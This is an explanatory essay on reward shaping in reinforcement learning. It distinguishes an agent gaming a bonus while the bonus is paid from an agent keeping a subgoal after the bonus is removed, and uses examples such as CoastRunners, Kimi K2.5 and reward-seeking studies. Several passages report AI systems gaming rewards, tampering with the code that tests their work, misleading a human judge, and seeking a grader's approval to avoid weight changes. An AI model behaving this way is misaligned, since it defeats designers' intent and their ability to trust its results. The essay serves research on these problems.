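# Gaming a Shaped Reward and Keeping a Subgoal After the Reward Is Removed

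## Rewards for intermediate steps, and the two failures they can cause

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, or reward, for the result, and changes its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The reward that matters most to the designer, such as the one for winning the game or answering correctly, often comes late or hardly ever, so designers commonly reward intermediate steps too. This extra reward is called a shaping reward, or bonus for short. The step that earns it is a subgoal, an intermediate state or action, such as picking up a key, that normally helps with the task.

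Two things can then go wrong. The program may exploit the bonus while it lasts and neglect the task, or it may keep pursuing the subgoal after the bonus has stopped, in situations where the subgoal is no longer useful. The two failures are superficially similar because in both the program does too much of something that was once rewarded.

An invented robot that carries parcels through an office building will help distinguish the two failures. At the start of each shift, the robot has one parcel, the recipient's office is behind a locked door, and the key hangs on a hook in the corridor. A delivery takes ten moves if the robot makes no mistakes. It picks up the key on the fifth move and hands over the parcel on the tenth. The designer gives the robot 10 points for the delivery, which is the task reward, the reward for what the designer wants done.

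### How an agent learns from reward

The robot is called the agent, and the building is its environment. At every step the agent observes the current state (where it stands and whether it holds the key) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may involve chance. For example, the robot might turn left at the end of the corridor with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. After each action the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, which for the parcel robot is zero on every move except the last. An episode is one complete run, which here is one shift.

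Training aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition of the return from time step t:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

Each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a robot about to make its ten correct moves has a return of 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1 points. A detour would lower the return, so discounting favours short routes.

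The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot is at the hook. Picking up the key and going on to the door leads to a delivery on the sixth move, worth 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.5 points. Walking on without the key, finding the door locked and coming back takes four more moves, which lowers the value to 9.1. A robot that chooses the action with the higher Q-value therefore takes the key without needing a bonus. The key has value only because it leads to a delivery. If someone permanently unlocked the door, the correct Q-value of picking up the key would drop below that of walking straight on.

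The agent can estimate these values from experience, for instance by averaging the returns that followed the same action in the same state. Other methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that preceded high returns more likely. Either way, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. For example, a robot that always repeated its best route so far would never find a shorter one.

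Rewards change the agent only during training. The agent's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network, encode its policy, and training changes them in response to reward. Once training stops, the policy is frozen. The robot still observes and chooses actions, but changing the reward no longer affects what it does. If the designer removes a bonus at that point, the robot keeps following the policy it learned with the bonus.

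### The same procedure with a language model

The same scheme applies to a language model, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, the model itself as the policy, and one complete response as an episode. The reward typically comes once, at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nearly all developers set the discount factor to 1, so that a long correct answer counts for as much as a short one.

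In a common type of training step, the model writes several answers to one question, a checker scores each answer, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a procedure of this kind. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average score is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, roughly in proportion to these differences, with limits on how much one step can change the model. The credit goes to the whole answer, so tokens that contributed nothing to its success can become more probable too.

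### Why designers pay for steps along the way

An untrained parcel robot in the corridor has four possible moves at each step, so ten random moves will be the right ten about once in a million tries (4¹⁰). Until that happens, every attempt earns zero, and the robot can't learn that one move is better than another. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* makes the same calculation for a real video game, in which the first reward is also for a key. To reach it, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chances of getting through each stage multiply, so the time a random player needs grows exponentially with the number of actions the player must get right. The same problem arises when language models reason at length. Yang and colleagues point out that the probability of finding a correct solution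 falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning.

Learning is still difficult after the first success. The delivery took ten moves (many more, if the robot wandered), and a single reward at the end does not show which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

In group-based training, a language model can get stuck. If all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the differences used to update the model are all zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

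A shaping reward breaks one long search into shorter ones. Suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point whenever it picks up the key. Five random moves reach the key once in 4⁵ tries, or about once in a thousand. Once the robot has learned those moves, it needs roughly another thousand tries to find the remaining five, so the whole search takes a couple of thousand tries instead of a million. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) trains the agent on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, but judges its performance on R alone. The designer hopes that an agent trained on the sum will also do well on R.

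Bonuses do not always help a learner that is stuck. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several recent methods, including some that reward intermediate progress, on a graph search task, in which a language model has to find its way through a network of linked points. When the model never produced a correct answer at the start, none of these methods got learning started, but adding easier problems to the training set did. This is only one artificial task, so it doesn't tell us much about shaping in general. The parcel robot has a similar limit, though, because a bonus for the key can't help a robot that never reaches the hook.

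Where shaping does help, designers often mean it to be temporary. Moonshot used two such bonuses to teach Kimi K2.5 to divide up its work. In that system one model, the orchestrator, can split a task into parts and pass them to subagents, which are copies of an earlier version of the model with frozen weights. With the task reward alone, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, the orchestrator tends to fall back on doing everything itself. So the team added a bonus for starting subagents:

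total reward = λ₁ × (bonus for starting subagents) + λ₂ × (bonus for finished subtasks) + task reward

An orchestrator that earns the first bonus for starting subagents can start a great many of them without dividing the task sensibly, a behaviour the team named "spurious parallelism". The second bonus reduces this incentive by rewarding finished subtasks. The team lowered both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training so that the final policy would be optimized for the task reward only.

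### The robot at the hook, before and after the bonus ends

The parcel robot has no second bonus to restrain it. Suppose it is at the hook with a hundred moves left in the shift, and the designer still gives 1 point per pickup. If it takes the key and delivers the parcel, the shift ends and the return is 1 + 9.5, or about 10.5 points. If it repeatedly picks up and drops the key until the shift ends, it collects fifty bonuses, worth about 31.9 points after discounting. The second policy's return is about three times as large, even though the robot never delivers the parcel. The better the learning method, the more likely the robot is to learn this second policy.

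This is gaming, which means collecting more reward in a way that sacrifices what the designer wanted. The robot has found the policy that scores best under R + F, so it has not malfunctioned. The boat in the racing game CoastRunners did much the same when it circled for points and never finished the race.

The designer could have closed this loophole. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the difference in "potential" between the state after a move and the state before it, where the potential is any fixed number the designer assigns to each state. For the robot, discounting aside, this means that dropping the key must subtract the reward that picking it up added, so repeating the two actions earns nothing. But the theorem only covers which policy is best under the reward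 in force, not what a robot will do with keys after the shaping reward is removed.

The second failure is retention, which means pursuing a subgoal more than a comparable agent never trained towards it would, after the subgoal's reward has stopped and where it no longer helps with the task. Suppose the designer cancels the bonus for taking the key, and the building manager props every door open. On every shift, the robot still stops at the hook, takes the key and carries it through an open doorway, so it delivers its parcel slightly late.

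The definition is long because it has to rule out other explanations for the same trip to the hook. If the doors were still locked, fetching the key would be the right thing to do even without a bonus. If the designer were still giving the bonus, the trip would still earn a reward. A robot that had never received key bonuses might also sometimes pick up a key by chance or through clumsy exploration, so someone has to check how often that happens before attributing the trips to the old bonus.

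An observer can therefore detect gaming only while the bonus is in place, and retention only after it is removed. During the bonus period, a robot that fetches one key per parcel and delivers every time looks well behaved, and an observer cannot tell whether it will later leave the key on its hook when the doors are open. What it does then may also depend on whether it keeps learning without the bonus, since a robot that has stopped learning cannot change.

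Moonshot's training curves for Kimi show the use of parallel subagents rising gradually along with accuracy. This rise does not establish that the starting bonus gave the model a lasting preference for subagents. Splitting a task can get it done sooner, and the training limited the number of steps in a way that favoured useful splitting, so a model that had simply learned a good method would produce the same curve. Testing for retention would require tasks on which subagents are useless and, for comparison, a similar model that had never received the bonus.

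Either failure can occur without the other. A robot that cycled the key all day might go straight to its deliveries after a short spell of training without the bonus. Another that fetched one key per parcel, as its designer had hoped, might still stop at the hook long after the doors were open. The question is whether seeing a robot game the bonus gives any reason to expect that it will keep fetching the key after the bonus is removed.

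## Gaming a reward while it is being paid

A behaviour counts as gaming only if the reward is still in force, the behaviour earns more of it than attempting the intended task would, and the behaviour serves the designer's purpose less well as a result. A robot that repeatedly picks up a key and lets go of it to earn points, without delivering the parcel, is gaming. A robot with a faulty gripper can behave the same way without gaming.

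Comparing the rewards earned distinguishes gaming from incompetence. An agent that has not learned its task earns little reward, and more training usually helps, whereas an agent that games its reward earns a lot without doing the task as intended, and more training makes it better at gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, therefore blame how designers specify the task rather than the learning algorithm. Their term covers any behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

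One of their examples is a robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A perfect stack might have earned just as much, but stacking is hard, and an arm that can't yet do it earns more by flipping. Krakovna and colleagues add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. A training run without gaming is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

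Researchers can recognise gaming only if they measure whether the designer's purpose is achieved separately from the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a soccer robot earns 10 points when the ball crosses the goal line. The ball's position is estimated from the robot's own sensors, which sometimes register a goal that never happened, so the researchers count the physical goals separately.

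Gaming also differs from tampering, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that produces the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every reward has a physical form, such as a function stored on a computer, and that an agent acting in the real world might alter it. In their extreme case, an advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The parcel robot games its reward when it cycles the key, because the designer's rule gives a point for every pickup. If it edited the points counter, it would be tampering. A better rule would stop the cycling, but stopping the editing would require a better-protected counter.

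Some cases are near the border between gaming a reward and tampering with it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between an object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had grasped the object. This misled the judge but did not alter the system that turned judgements into reward, so it is closer to gaming.

### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and, if they can, ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who described the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, so OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for testing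 reinforcement learning systems on racing games.

The trained boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement so that it always hit the targets just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players.

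Retellings of this case often omit that the points were the game's own score, not a bonus for hitting targets that OpenAI's researchers added to help the boat learn to finish. Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward, which would imply a separate task reward for finishing, but Clark and Amodei mention none. The researchers had used an existing score that was a poor measure of racing.

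Clark and Amodei report no run in which the points stopped. They do not describe the boat in a game without targets, in one where targets no longer scored, or after further training on a reward for finishing. So the boat is a clear case of gaming but provides no evidence about retention.

### Why circling wins

As an invented example, suppose a run lasts 200 steps. A boat that sails the course crosses the finish line on the last step and earns 50 points. A boat that circles earns 3 points every 10 steps, or 60 over the run. Circling is therefore the better policy under this reward, which is the only standard the learner's training supplies.

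Discounting makes the difference larger. With γ at 0.99, the 50 points at the finish line are worth only about 6.8 at the start because they arrive so late. The circling boat's points are worth about 24.8 because it collects them throughout the run. Bonuses are usually small but start early and repeat often, while the task reward comes once and late, which makes it hard for the task reward to outweigh them.

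Without discounting, if the targets took 15 steps to reappear instead of 10, the circling boat would complete 13 rounds and earn 39 points, while a racing boat would earn 50. The same algorithm, trained in the same way, should then produce a boat that finishes its races. Since the only difference is how long the targets take to reappear, neither result would be good evidence that the algorithm produces agents with a special attachment to targets or to racing.

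Most of the remedies Clark and Amodei suggest change what the agent learns from. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its runs, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. The agent could also train on many racing games and infer that finishing is usually the point, though they warn that this inference could go wrong too.

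### A bicycle, a ball and a key

In older cases the designers did add a bonus for intermediate steps. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned the bonus whenever it was heading towards the goal and lost nothing when it was heading away.

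*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes the agent as circling the goal instead, as do some later papers. It also describes the loop as physically stable. If so, circling helped the agent avoid falling over, and the bonus may not have been the only reason it circled.

In a lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues, Toryn Klassen reduced the problem to four positions on the way to a goal. Every move between positions loses 1 point, and reaching the goal gains 100. The designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. With no discounting or time limit, a bicycle that goes back and forth indefinitely will eventually collect more points than one that rides straight to the goal.

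The soccer case is even simpler. *Specification Gaming Examples*, which credits it to Ng and colleagues, describes a robot that received a bonus for touching the ball and learned to reach the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible. The entry is one sentence long and gives no numbers, so it is better treated as an anecdote than as an experiment. The list also includes a real counterpart to the parcel robot's trick with the key. An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge found a way to make a key reappear, through either a flaw in the software running the game or a deliberate feature of it.

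These subgoals were sensible, since a cyclist has to ride towards the goal to reach it and a soccer player has to touch the ball. But the agent could earn the bonus, undo the progress while losing less reward than it had earned, and earn the bonus again. The soccer robot lost no reward when it moved slightly away from the ball.

### A shaping reward that no loop can exploit

The remedy of Ng and colleagues is to charge the agent for undoing a step. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

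F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ (phi) is the potential, the designer's fixed number for a state.

To see why this works, take a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The three shaping rewards, each discounted according to when it arrives, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the sum gives γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) once each with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a path of any length, the total depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of moves. If the path never ends, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy that starts from s₀.

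In the parcel robot example, let the potential be 1 when the robot holds the key and 0 when it doesn't, and again set γ to 0.99. Picking up the key earns 0.99. Dropping it on the next move loses 1, which is 0.99 after one step of discounting, so the cycle earns 0. A robot that takes the key and delivers the parcel also gains 0.99 at the hook. It then loses 0.01 on each of the four moves on which it carries the key, and 1 more on the final move, when the shift ends and the potential returns to 0. After discounting, these losses also cancel the gain. The delivery is therefore worth 9.5 points, the same as without shaping, and cycling the key all day is worth 0, compared with 31.9 under the simple bonus of 1 point per pickup.

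A reward that totals zero can still help the robot learn because of its timing. A learner that updates its value estimates after every move can learn from the reward it gets at the hook, without waiting for a delivery. For simple learners of this kind, the effect is equivalent to starting them with higher value estimates in the states the designer favours.

The cancellation prevents an agent from raising its total return by looping, but Bahrpeyma notes that this result is often overstated. Individual moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, and the shaping rewards over a whole loop need not add up to exactly zero. For example, a robot that starts with the key in its hand, drops it and picks it up again loses about 0.02 points.

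In Klassen's example, the designer can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward still earns a net 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. Going forward and back again therefore loses 2 points, the same as it would without shaping.

The general result follows from the same cancellation. If Q is the value of an action under the task reward alone, its value with shaping is Q − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it can't change which action is best. The relation holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it.

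The theorem lets the designer choose the potential. Ideally, a state's potential would be the highest return the agent could achieve from it, but a designer who knew that would have little need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In one of their test problems, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal, losing 1 point per step. They set the potential to −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each new flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The agent gets credit for every subgoal but gains nothing by visiting the same flag twice.

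The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state and stay fixed during training, although later work extends the result to potentials that change, provided the designer handles the changes consistently. The potential must also be bounded, so that the leftover term vanishes on an endless path. If episodes end, the potential should be zero at every ending. Without this last condition, a parcel robot that reached the end of a hundred-move shift still holding the key would keep about 0.37 unearned points. That is too little to outweigh a delivery, but with a larger potential the mistake could be serious.

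Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward not of this form can make a worse policy score highest in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Agents will not necessarily game every other kind of bonus, though. For example, a simple bonus for the key would be harmless if the robot had no way to put the key down.

Two limits matter more in practice. The theorem establishes which policies are best, but not how quickly a learner will find one or what it will do if training ends early. It also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policies for the task reward, even if the designer chose that reward badly. In the case of the CoastRunners boat, if the game's score is the task reward, then circling is already the best policy, and potential-based shaping would preserve it. The theorem could help only a designer who had first written a reward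 for finishing and then added rewards for the targets as an extra.

### Caps and one-time bonuses

Many designers use simpler protections against gaming. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) trained agents to follow instructions such as putting a red ball next to a green key, and gave them a bonus for completing relevant smaller tasks, such as going to the red ball. Each smaller task earned its bonus only once per episode, so an agent gained nothing by going back and forth to the ball. When the agent completed the whole instruction, *ELLA* subtracted the agent's bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from its final reward. A successful run was then worth the same as it would have been without bonuses.

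An agent that fails keeps its bonuses under this scheme, so their size still matters. If the parcel robot received a single 12-point bonus for taking the key but lost that bonus on delivery, it would do best to take the key and stand still until the end of the shift. It would keep 12 points, compared with 9.5 for a delivery. Limiting how many times an agent can earn a bonus prevents loops, but it doesn't by itself ensure that finishing the task earns more than stopping early.

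The humanoid soccer robot in *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) gets a larger reward for kicking the ball faster towards the goal, up to a maximum of 6.0. The cap is meant to stop the robot from exploiting the reward with excessively fast kicks, but it would not stop a robot from collecting a modest reward over and over.

The 2026 soccer robot comes closer to the approach of Ng and colleagues. It gains reward for reducing its distance to the ball and normally loses reward when the distance grows, so it can't gain by backing away and approaching again. The designers switch off the distance term when the ball advances towards the goal after a successful dribble, because they did not want to punish the robot for sending the ball ahead of itself. With this exception, gains and losses no longer cancel exactly, but the robot can exploit that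 only by moving the ball in the right direction. The designers also give no reward for progress whenever the robot loses sight of the ball, because a bad estimate of the ball's position could otherwise look like progress.

### Language models that kept rotating the picture

One-time bonuses did not prevent gaming in a recent project with vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, trained such models to answer questions about pictures that might be sideways, mirrored or full of tiny print. The model could write short programs to rotate, flip or crop the picture before it answered. With a reward for the answer alone, the researchers warn, training often produces brittle behaviour, such as abnormal rates of tool use. They therefore combined several rewards:

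total reward = reward for the answer + β₁ × (tool bonuses) − β₂ × (penalties)

They labelled each training question with the tools it required. If a question required two tools, each could earn the model half a point. The model could earn the bonus for a rotation or a flip only once, when it first used the right one. The bonus for cropping depended on how well the crop overlapped with the relevant part of the picture, and only an improvement on the best crop so far earned anything. In principle, this prevents the model from collecting repeated bonuses for the same progress, as happened in the bicycle example.

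The models still collected bonuses for actions that did nothing for the answer. Guo and colleagues saw them keep cropping for tiny improvements in overlap long after they had determined the answer, and rotate pictures that were already upright. A model could also try rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees in turn, even if the first had put the picture upright. A one-time bonus stops an agent from earning the same bonus twice, but the agent can still try everything that might earn it once. This approach would suit a model that is bad at judging which way up a picture is, and Guo and colleagues found that even leading models of the time were bad at it.

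In one example from Guo and colleagues, a model trained without the penalties was given a picture that needed a 90-degree turn. It made the correct turn on its first try, but kept rotating and flipping until it had spoiled the picture, and then answered wrongly. They attribute this to the model maximizing its tool bonus. But the model had already earned the bonus for the required rotation, and the extra turns lost it the reward for a correct answer. Trying every rotation may still have raised its average reward across many pictures, in which case the policy was gaming the reward even though it lost points here. The model may also simply have been clumsy, and one transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

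To discourage such behaviour, Guo and colleagues penalized models for taking two or more tool steps beyond what a question required, for rotating or flipping a picture that needed no tools, and for reaching a correct answer after cropping the wrong part of the picture. They then trained versions of their smallest model without the tool bonuses or without the penalties. The scores below come from four of the tests they used.

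| Test | Bonuses and penalties | No tool bonuses | No penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in upside-down pictures (OCRBench) | 72.3 | 60.9 | 68.3 |
| Questions about mirrored charts (ChartQAPro) | 30.1 | 28.9 | 24.3 |
| Finding small details (V*) | 83.7 | 78.5 | 71.2 |
| Questions that need several tools (MVToolBench) | 60.1 | 50.7 | 55.9 |

The full combination did best on every test. The last two columns show that bonuses without penalties were better than no bonuses where the task required turning the picture or using several tools, but worse on small details and mirrored charts. On small details, the model scored below the 74.6 it had reached before this training. So a bonus that agents can game may still do more good than harm, depending on how often the task calls for the behaviour it rewards.

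Gaming may not explain all of the drop in scores without penalties, though. The penalty for cropping the wrong area also teaches the model where to look, so removing it could lower the scores of a model that never gamed a bonus. The version without tool bonuses also doesn't show what happens when a bonus ends, because that model never received one during its reinforcement learning.

### Identical circles, different agents

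An agent that games a reward has found a counterexample to the designer's assumption that a high score goes with the intended result, such as a finished race or a correct answer. The designer can confirm this by adding up the points, without knowing how the agent works internally. A person who steered the boat around the lagoon by hand would expose the same fault in the score.

While the targets still give points, agents that work in quite different ways could steer the boat in the same circle and earn the same 60 points, so the score isn't enough to tell how an agent produces the behaviour. One agent might have learned simply to turn the rudder when it sees the lagoon, without predicting what the turn will bring. Another might steer by estimates of how many points each action leads to, which would fall if it kept learning through lap after lap without points. A third might watch the score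 on the screen and do whatever has recently made it rise.

The three boats could behave very differently once the targets stopped giving points. The boat that tracks the score might leave the lagoon within a few laps, even with frozen weights. The other two would keep circling if their weights were frozen. If training continued, both might change course, perhaps at different speeds. We can't tell from Clark and Amodei's account which of these boats OpenAI had trained, and a longer recording of it circling for points would not help. Someone would have to change the reward, and the result would depend on exactly what they changed and on whether the boat could still learn.

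## What it can mean to remove a reward

The parcel robot's designer could stop paying for keys in several ways, and the robot might go on fetching them after one of these changes but not after another. When someone reports that an agent kept pursuing a subgoal after its reward ended, the report could describe any of four tests:

1. In a frozen run, the designer ends training, stops the bonus and watches the robot work with fixed weights.
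2. In continued training, the designer stops the bonus but goes on updating the weights, so the robot learns from deliveries alone.
3. In a belief change, the designer leads the robot to believe that keys no longer earn points, whether or not that is true.
4. In a usefulness test, the designer makes the key useless or costly, for example by propping the doors open or moving the hook far off the route.

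Researchers can combine these. For instance, they usually run a usefulness test with frozen weights, because an agent that is still learning might drop the behaviour during the test.

### Why a frozen policy carries on

The frozen run is the easiest of these tests to carry out, but it reveals almost nothing about why an agent does what it does. To see why, write the robot's policy as π(a | s, θ), the probability that it takes action a in state s when its weights are θ. The reward is not part of the state. For each action taken, a simple training method changes the weights by

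Δθ = α × (G − b) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here α sets the size of the change, G is the return that followed the action, and b is a typical return for comparison. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The bonus is part of G, and G appears only in this formula. Once training ends, nobody computes the formula, so the bonus cannot affect what the robot does. If the robot at the hook takes the key with probability 0.98 when training ends, it will keep doing so with that probability whether the designer gives it a point, gives it nothing or deducts a hundred points.

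The same is true of any frozen policy that doesn't receive the reward as an input. A robot that cycled the key for points will keep cycling it, and one that fetched a single key per parcel will keep fetching one per parcel. The first robot was gaming the bonus, and its persistence isn't evidence that it has come to value keys.

The writer Gwern gives a simple example in an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A small network with no inputs chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0, so the network learns to choose left. After training stops, someone swaps the rewards, and the network keeps choosing left and gets 0. It would be odd to conclude that the network is attached to the left lever, since it cannot detect the swap.

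A frozen run has practical uses. If a language model searches the web too often at the end of training, it will probably do the same for users after release. And if a frozen agent changes its behaviour when the reward is removed, it must be getting information about the reward from somewhere. But the agent usually carries on as before, which almost every explanation of its behaviour predicts.

Animals can't be tested with learning turned off, because they never stop learning. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent whose training has ended chooses actions without learning, whereas continual learners such as humans do both at once. A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food stops has had the chance to learn that pressing no longer brings food, but a released language model with fixed weights has had no such chance to adjust.

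### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations inside the network that led to it, and that this does not by itself make reward the agent's aim. Turner was disputing a common inference, that reinforcement learning agents want reward because training favours whatever earns it. Of the three boats imagined in the lagoon, for example, the one that simply turns its rudder earns as many points as the one that watches its score.

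Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In Turner's example, the task is to eat pizza, and a reward optimizer would take the reward and leave the pizza. For the parcel robot, the equivalent choice would be between a button that adds 10 points to its score and a delivery that adds none. The robot doesn't face this choice in a frozen run.

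In a later essay, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner distinguishes a conceptual claim from a prediction. The conceptual claim is that reward is not by definition what a trained agent aims at. The prediction is that trained systems will not in fact aim mainly at their reward signal. Only the conceptual claim matters for interpreting a frozen run, and it follows from how training works. The prediction is harder to defend, and Turner has withdrawn one argument for it. That argument was that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so it has no tendency to seek reward that training could strengthen. Language models, however, have already read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins.

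Turner also points out that most of what people call reward hacking is unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. An agent can find such a solution without aiming at the reward signal. One commenter on the essay replied that models like OpenAI's o3 do aim at something close to reward, because they sometimes "solve" a task in odd ways that training never rewarded, including by tampering with the code that tests their work. The commenter doubted, though, that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. They disagree partly about how close to reward a model's aim must be to count as aiming at reward.

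### Agents that can respond without new weights

Turner restricted the 2022 argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without building a model of the environment to plan with. Even an agent trained this way can respond to a change in reward while its weights stay fixed, if the reward is one of its inputs. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network received its previous action and the reward that followed as inputs, and the training program used the same rewards to adjust its weights. After enough training, the network could keep learning within each task with its weights fixed, by trying actions and using the resulting rewards to choose better ones.

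Gwern's second network faces the same two levers but also receives its history of rewards, and its training includes swaps. After a new swap it chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other, even though its weights haven't changed. In effect it has learned to estimate how likely a swap is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time, the bad one does so 20 percent of the time, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 1 percent. An unrewarded pull is then four times as likely if there has been a swap. After three unrewarded pulls in a row, the odds are still about 3 to 2 against a swap, but after four they are about 2.6 to 1 in favour. Gwern concludes that a training method which does no planning can still produce an agent that pursues reward, so the type of method doesn't determine whether the agent will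 do so.

Removing a reward is more complicated when the agent plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, an agent that learns one model to predict the results of its actions and another to predict the reward. Before each move, it generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts their results, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the most promising sequences. If its weights are frozen, the predicted rewards it plans with can be out of date.

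Suppose a planner of this kind controls the parcel robot, with the doors open and the bonus cancelled. Stopping for the key now delays delivery from the ninth move to the tenth, which lowers the value of the delivery from 9.23 points to 9.14. But if the frozen reward model still predicts a point for the key, worth 0.96 after discounting, the planner calculates a total of 10.10 points for stopping and takes the key. Correcting the reward model alone would make the planner skip the key on the next delivery, because it plans from whatever rewards the model predicts.

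Other agents can reason about whoever or whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards without representing the grader doesn't count. The definition covers models that seek approval as an end in itself and those that seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights.

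A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the reward, and the designer can change the reward without changing those beliefs. The model may drop a behaviour as soon as it comes to believe that the grader no longer rewards it, or keep it up long after the reward is removed if it believes the reward is still there.

### Changing the belief and leaving the reward alone

The simplest way to change a language model's beliefs about its grader would be to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognise a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. They instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and transcripts, written as though the new belief were true. This training changes the weights by teaching the model to predict text,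 without rewarding its behaviour. The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how AI models respond, because a model could simply imitate a description of those responses.

A model that learns that its grader prefers one style of code may also infer that users prefer it, and adopt the style to please them. To separate the two motives, the researchers gave the grader and another party, such as the users, opposing preferences. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred one style and the users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy follows the grader, its behaviour can't be explained as an attempt to please the users.

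The same design would work for a subgoal such as calling a search tool. In one set of documents, searches would earn credit from the grader but annoy users, and in the other, they would earn no credit but users would welcome them. Nobody could run this test on a simple parcel robot whose only inputs are its position and whether it holds the key, because it has no beliefs about graders to change.

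### What retention requires

Retention is a difference between two probabilities:

retention = P(subgoal | trained towards it) − P(subgoal | never trained towards it)

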